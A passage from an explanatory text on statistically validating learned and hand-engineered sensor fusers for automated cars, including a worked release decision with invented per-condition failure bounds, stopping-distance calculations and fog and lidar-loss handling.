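Hand-engineered fusion needs just as many trials, because the 3/n rule applies to any system.

The contradiction test is easier with a Kalman filter. In the earlier example of the two cars, engineers could calculate that the validation gate accepts any radar range between about 40 and 60 metres, then test just inside and outside those limits. With a learned fuser, they have to search for the most harmful contradictions, and the search may miss some.

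The filter's stated uncertainty is also simpler to check in each condition, because the filter outputs a covariance. The filter may still fail the check in fog if its error figures come from clear weather.

Engineers should repeat the tests after changing a rule, just as they should after retraining. Changing one threshold can affect how other rules behave, and retraining a camera detector can make the filter's error figures wrong even if the filter is unchanged.

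Uber's test cars had driven the route of the Tempe crash about 50,000 times, but those trips didn't necessarily provide much evidence about people pushing bicycles across the road away from a crosswalk. The sample size for that hazard is the number of times a car met such a person, which may have been close to zero.

### A release decision

Suppose a developer wants to release a Level 3 highway car with a learned fuser for cameras, lidar and radar. Before testing, the developer sets a limit for every condition in which the car will drive itself. The 95% upper bound on failures has to be below 1 in 100,000 encounters with a person or vehicle in the car's path. A failure means that the fuser reports the obstacle too late for the car to stop. The encounters are independent and played no part in training. All the figures are invented:

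| Condition | Encounters | Failures | 95% upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, 100 km/h | 1,200,000 | 4 | 1 in 131,000 | drive |
| Clear night, 100 km/h | 400,000 | 0 | 1 in 133,000 | drive |
| Rain, 100 km/h | 350,000 | 6 | 1 in 30,000 | slow down |
| Rain, 60 km/h | 350,000 | 0 | 1 in 117,000 | drive |
| Fog, 60 km/h | 20,000 | 0 | 1 in 6,700 | hand over |
| No lidar data, 60 km/h | 50,000 | 30 | 1 in 1,200 | stop |

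Pooling the three conditions at 100 km/h would give 10 failures in 1.95 million encounters and an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 115,000, so the fuser would pass and the car would drive at 100 km/h in rain.

Slowing down helps because the car can stop in a shorter distance:

d = vt + v² / 2a

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, the car needs 110 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 43 metres from 60 km/h. The fuser missed six obstacles at the longer distance and none at the shorter one. The developer chose both speeds before seeing the results, because a lower limit chosen afterwards might fit only those six failures. Driving at 60 km/h can be dangerous if other traffic is much faster, so the developer would also have to keep the car off some highways in rain.

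The fuser didn't fail in any of its 20,000 fog encounters, but that is too few to justify trusting it there. The car therefore asks the driver to take over in fog, which it must first detect with a fog monitor. About 60 foggy stretches without a miss would show that the monitor misses at most 1 in 20. Unrecognised fog would then add at most 1 failure in about 133,000 fog encounters. This figure comes from multiplying the limits on the monitor's miss rate and the fuser's failure rate, which assumes that the two fail independently. Fog that causes both to fail would break that assumption, so the developer should deliberately test for it.

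The driver may need 10 seconds to take over, and a car at 100 km/h travels 278 metres in that time. The car should begin slowing as soon as it issues a takeover request, and stop if the driver does not respond.

Without lidar, the fuser is far too unreliable for normal driving, but the car still has to use it while stopping. If stopping takes 20 seconds and the car meets two obstacles an hour, the chance of missing one during the stop is about 1 in 110,000 for each loss of the lidar. That is acceptable if such losses are rare. If sleet usually causes them, the developer has to repeat the test in sleet, because the cameras will also perform worse there.

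Engineers find another problem in the contradiction test. When they rotate the lidar by 1 degree, the fused positions shift with it, but the stated error doesn't change. The developer delays the release and adds a separate check that compares the edges of objects in the lidar data with those in the images. If the edges differ by more than 0.3 degrees, or about 26 centimetres at 50 metres, the car hands control to the driver and stops if the driver doesn't respond. After the check passes its own tests, the developer releases the car for clear weather at up to 100 km/h and rain at up to 60 km/h.

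A hand-engineered fuser with the same results should get the same permissions. If it had no failures in 300,000 fog encounters and the learned one had been tested in only 20,000, only the hand-engineered fuser would be allowed in fog, whatever their average scores. If the developer retrains the learned fuser with more fog data, the cars should keep the old version until the new one has passed in every condition, including clear weather, where the old version already worked.
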